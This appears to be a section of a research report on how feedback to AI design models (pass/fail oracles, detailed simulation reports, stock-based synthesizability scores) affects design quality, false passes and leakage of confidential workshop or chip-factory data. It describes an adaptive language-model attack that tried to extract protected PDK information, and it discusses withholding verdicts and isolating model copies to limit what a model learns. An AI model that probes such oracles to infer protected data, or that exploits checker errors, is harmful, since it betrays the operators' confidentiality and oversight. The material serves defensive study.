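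Each model had one attempt of up to three hours per mechanism. The table shows how many of the 46 final designs passed a separate evaluation.

| What the designer received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| A simulator, with the designer choosing the tests | 8 | 10 |
| The full set of tests, with pass/fail results | 0 | 8 |
| The full set of tests, with detailed reports | 22 | 19 |

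Replacing the detailed reports with pass/fail results cut Astra's successes from 22 to 0 and Grok's from 19 to 8. The effect on Astra was probably smaller than this drop suggests, because Astra delivered some partial results early and those runs never finished their evaluation. Even so, both models did better with a simulator and tests they chose themselves than with pass/fail results from a better set of tests.

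Detailed feedback helped Grok fix a door latch. One version passed 13 of 15 checks but failed the two that required the latch to catch again after the door closed. Grok added a shoulder to catch the strike plate, and the next version passed all 15. That version still failed overall because the latch overlapped the faceplate, so Grok cut a small recess there, and the design passed. With only an overall verdict, Grok would have received the same "fail" for the first two of these versions.

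However, these reports described physics, which operators have no reason to hide. A design model could run its own simulations and see every measurement, while the manufacturability oracle restricted only the answers about the workshop. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a pass/fail oracle would reduce design quality, although nobody appears to have tested such an oracle alongside unrestricted simulations.

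Memory of earlier attempts may also matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave Grok up to eight attempts per mechanism and records of its earlier attempts, it solved 36 of the 46. Some of that gain came from the extra attempts, and operators would lose the rest if they reset the model between attempts.

A longer experiment in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* also suggests that more detailed feedback helps. GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each of 50 engineering parts. Until the sixth attempt, the feedback mainly showed which requirements had passed or failed, which is already more than a single verdict. After that, it also included the size of each failure and the load that caused it, and the model's scores jumped. By the end, GPT-5.5 met 60.5% of the requirements on average and all of them for nine parts. No matching run left out the extra details,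 so it is unclear how much of the jump they caused.

Three of the nine successes came mostly from fixing labels and mass data that the checker needed, because the parts were already largely sound. A model that received only "fail" might have redesigned the parts.

Other studies vary how detailed the feedback is but don't test pass/fail feedback. *CADDesigner* (2025) found that removing detailed error messages slowed an agent's corrections and reduced its success rate. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) gave a team of agents exact measurements and a critique of rendered images. The average error in the shape of their parts was 0.74, compared with 28.37 for a single attempt by one model. But 88 of the 100 parts needed no correction, so much of the improvement must have come from the planning and reference material the team also had.

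More information can make results worse. AGENTDRC normally gave its agents the four most relevant shapes near each violation. When Liu and colleagues raised this to ten, success within five runs fell from 55.7% to 40.9%. *MoMHa* (2026), which automatically improves the software around a language model, reached 41.0% accuracy on a text-classification task when it received only scores. Adding written summaries lowered this to 34.9%, while full records of each run raised it to 57.0%. The likely reason is that the summaries hid which step had failed.

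An itemized report can also point to the wrong repair. In some of AGENTDRC's hardest tasks, the checker reported two connections that were too close together, but moving them apart would have caused new violations. The shortest solution was to extend a piece of metal on another layer so that the stricter spacing rule no longer applied.

Some of the most useful information in these experiments was about the design itself. When Liu and colleagues sorted the shapes in a layout by how close they were to the violation, instead of listing all their coordinates together, Gemini 2.0's success rate within five runs rose from 14.2% to 38.3%. A design model already has its own layout, so operators can sort the shapes this way without revealing anything about a factory.

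### Hiding a chip factory's data

In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) tested a compromise between verdicts and full reports. Language models chose component sizes for two circuits, while the chip factory's confidential files stayed on a separate computer. After each simulation, the models received selected measurements and a simplified description of the circuit. Within 15 rounds, seven of eleven models met the requirements for an oscillator, and four met those for an amplifier.

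Li and Kim also removed parts of the feedback, though with only one model and one run for each variation. The model met the requirements in three rounds when a program suggested how to adjust the oscillator's tuning curve, but failed to meet them in five rounds without that program.

Li and Kim then tried to extract protected information in 20 trials, including ten sessions with a language model that adapted its attacks. None of the trials exposed a protected name or value, but the tests searched for exact text, so they would have missed anything that a model inferred. Li and Kim acknowledge that someone could combine many measurements of individual transistors to estimate the factory's confidential device characteristics. They write that "too much feedback risks leaking design or PDK information" (PDK stands for process design kit).

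### Designing for a laboratory's own stock

Drug designers have a similar problem, because a promising molecule is useless if the laboratory can't make it. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) points out that two similar molecules can need very different reactions, depending partly on which ingredients are available. A simple score based on a molecule's structure can therefore be misleading.

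Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025), in *Generate what you can make*, built an oracle from the ingredients in stock at a Leiden University laboratory. They used a planning program that works backward from a molecule, splitting it into simpler ones until every piece is in stock. The program found a route for about 60% of drug-like molecules using the laboratory's 5,955 ingredients, compared with about 70% using 17.4 million commercial ingredients. The routes from the laboratory's stock were two steps longer on average.

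The planning program was too slow to check every proposal, so Hassen and colleagues trained a faster model to predict its results. They then trained a molecule generator using the faster model's score and a prediction of whether each molecule would act on a chosen protein. They trained another generator with a score based on the commercial stock.

The laboratory could make similar numbers of the two generators' molecules from its own stock. The second generator had learned nothing about that stock, so the result is encouraging for filtering. A workshop might likewise train a design model on the trade's general abilities and check its designs privately.

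Each generator produced more than 20,000 promising candidates, but the two sets had only 1,124 molecules in common and formed separate clusters. The generator that used the general score produced few molecules in some of the areas that the laboratory's score favored, so filtering could miss good designs there. The separation also suggests that a large enough sample of designs could reveal which stock the oracle had used, even if nobody published the list.

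### False passes

An oracle that is right about most designs can still be wrong about most of the ones it approves. Suppose 1% of designs are buildable, and the oracle approves 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 designs, it approves 95 of the 100 buildable ones and 198 of the 9,900 others, so 95 of its 293 approvals, or about a third, are correct.

Improving either the oracle or the design model would help. If the oracle approved only 0.1% of unbuildable designs, about 91% of the designs it approved would be buildable. If the oracle stayed the same but 20% of the model's designs were buildable, that share would be about 92%.

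In Hassen and colleagues' study, 32,907 molecules passed the fast scores for being both active and makeable from the laboratory's stock, but the planning program found routes for only 20,055. The other 39% were false passes by the program's standard. The program can also be wrong. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) stresses that such tools don't guarantee that chemists can make a molecule. The laboratory made all three candidates that experts selected, but their routes were only one or two steps long.

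A model that optimizes its designs will find the oracle's mistakes, even if it isn't trying to exploit them. Suppose a workshop's minimum wall thickness is 0.8 mm, but someone entered 0.6 mm in the oracle's rule set. For walls chosen at random between 0 and 5 mm, the oracle is wrong only 4% of the time. But a model minimizing weight will reduce the wall to 0.6 mm, so every finished part will be a false pass.

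The molecule generators showed a milder version of this problem. On ordinary drug-like molecules, the fast scores usually reached an F1 above 0.8. F1 penalizes both false passes and wrongly rejected molecules. On the generators' own molecules, most fell to about 0.7. Optimization had moved the generators toward molecules unlike those in the scores' training data, and the scores were less reliable on these unfamiliar molecules.

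Missing checks can also produce false passes. When Li and Kim disabled the measurements of the oscillator's tuning curve, the model passed in two rounds instead of three because the software no longer tested that requirement. In the amplifier task, Claude Opus 4.8's final design had enough gain and bandwidth, but a stability check showed that it would have been unstable.

CADSmith approved a quadcopter frame with small gaps between its arms and its hub, even though a separate model had examined its measurements and three rendered images. Still, when that model had no images, the average error on complex parts rose from 1.42 to 49.68. In the mechanism experiment, by contrast, removing images from only the designer reduced Astra's successes from 22 to 20 and Grok's from 19 to 18. Images may therefore matter more for checking a design than for producing it.

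### Independent final checks

A second check can remove most of the false passes if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, it approves 90 of the 95 sound designs and only 4 of the 198 false passes, so about 96% of the designs that pass both checks are sound. But if both checks use the rule set with the wrong wall thickness, the second one adds almost nothing. A machinist's review or a test piece is more likely to catch that error than another program with the same rules.

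Chip designers need a similar separation between the agent that produces a design and whoever uses it next. In *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, a survey of 115 systems, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the next tool or engineer may still reject a result that passes the producer's own tests. For example, an agent may simplify a circuit by its own measure, but the next stage should reject the circuit if it no longer behaves like the original.

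Operators can withhold the result of the final check from the design model and collect several approved designs beforehand in case some fail. If a third of approved designs are buildable and the errors are independent, eight designs give about a 96% chance that at least one is buildable. The machinist can then test them in turn without telling the model which ones failed. To limit what any one copy of the model learns, operators could collect the designs from eight isolated copies, each of which stops at its first approval.

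Returning the final verdict to the model leaks more information when the oracle is unreliable. If only a third of approved designs are sound, the verdict carries about 0.9 bits on average. If 96% are sound, the average falls to about 0.25 bits, although a failure would carry about 4.6 bits. A machinist who adds that the wall warped during milling reveals more than the verdict alone.

Verdicts from the final check also fall outside the leakage limit for a frozen rule set, because they depend on the real workshop. If a part passes the oracle but fails the final check, the rule set doesn't match the workshop. Operators can correct the rule set before the next project instead of reporting the failure to the model, and count the correction like any other update.
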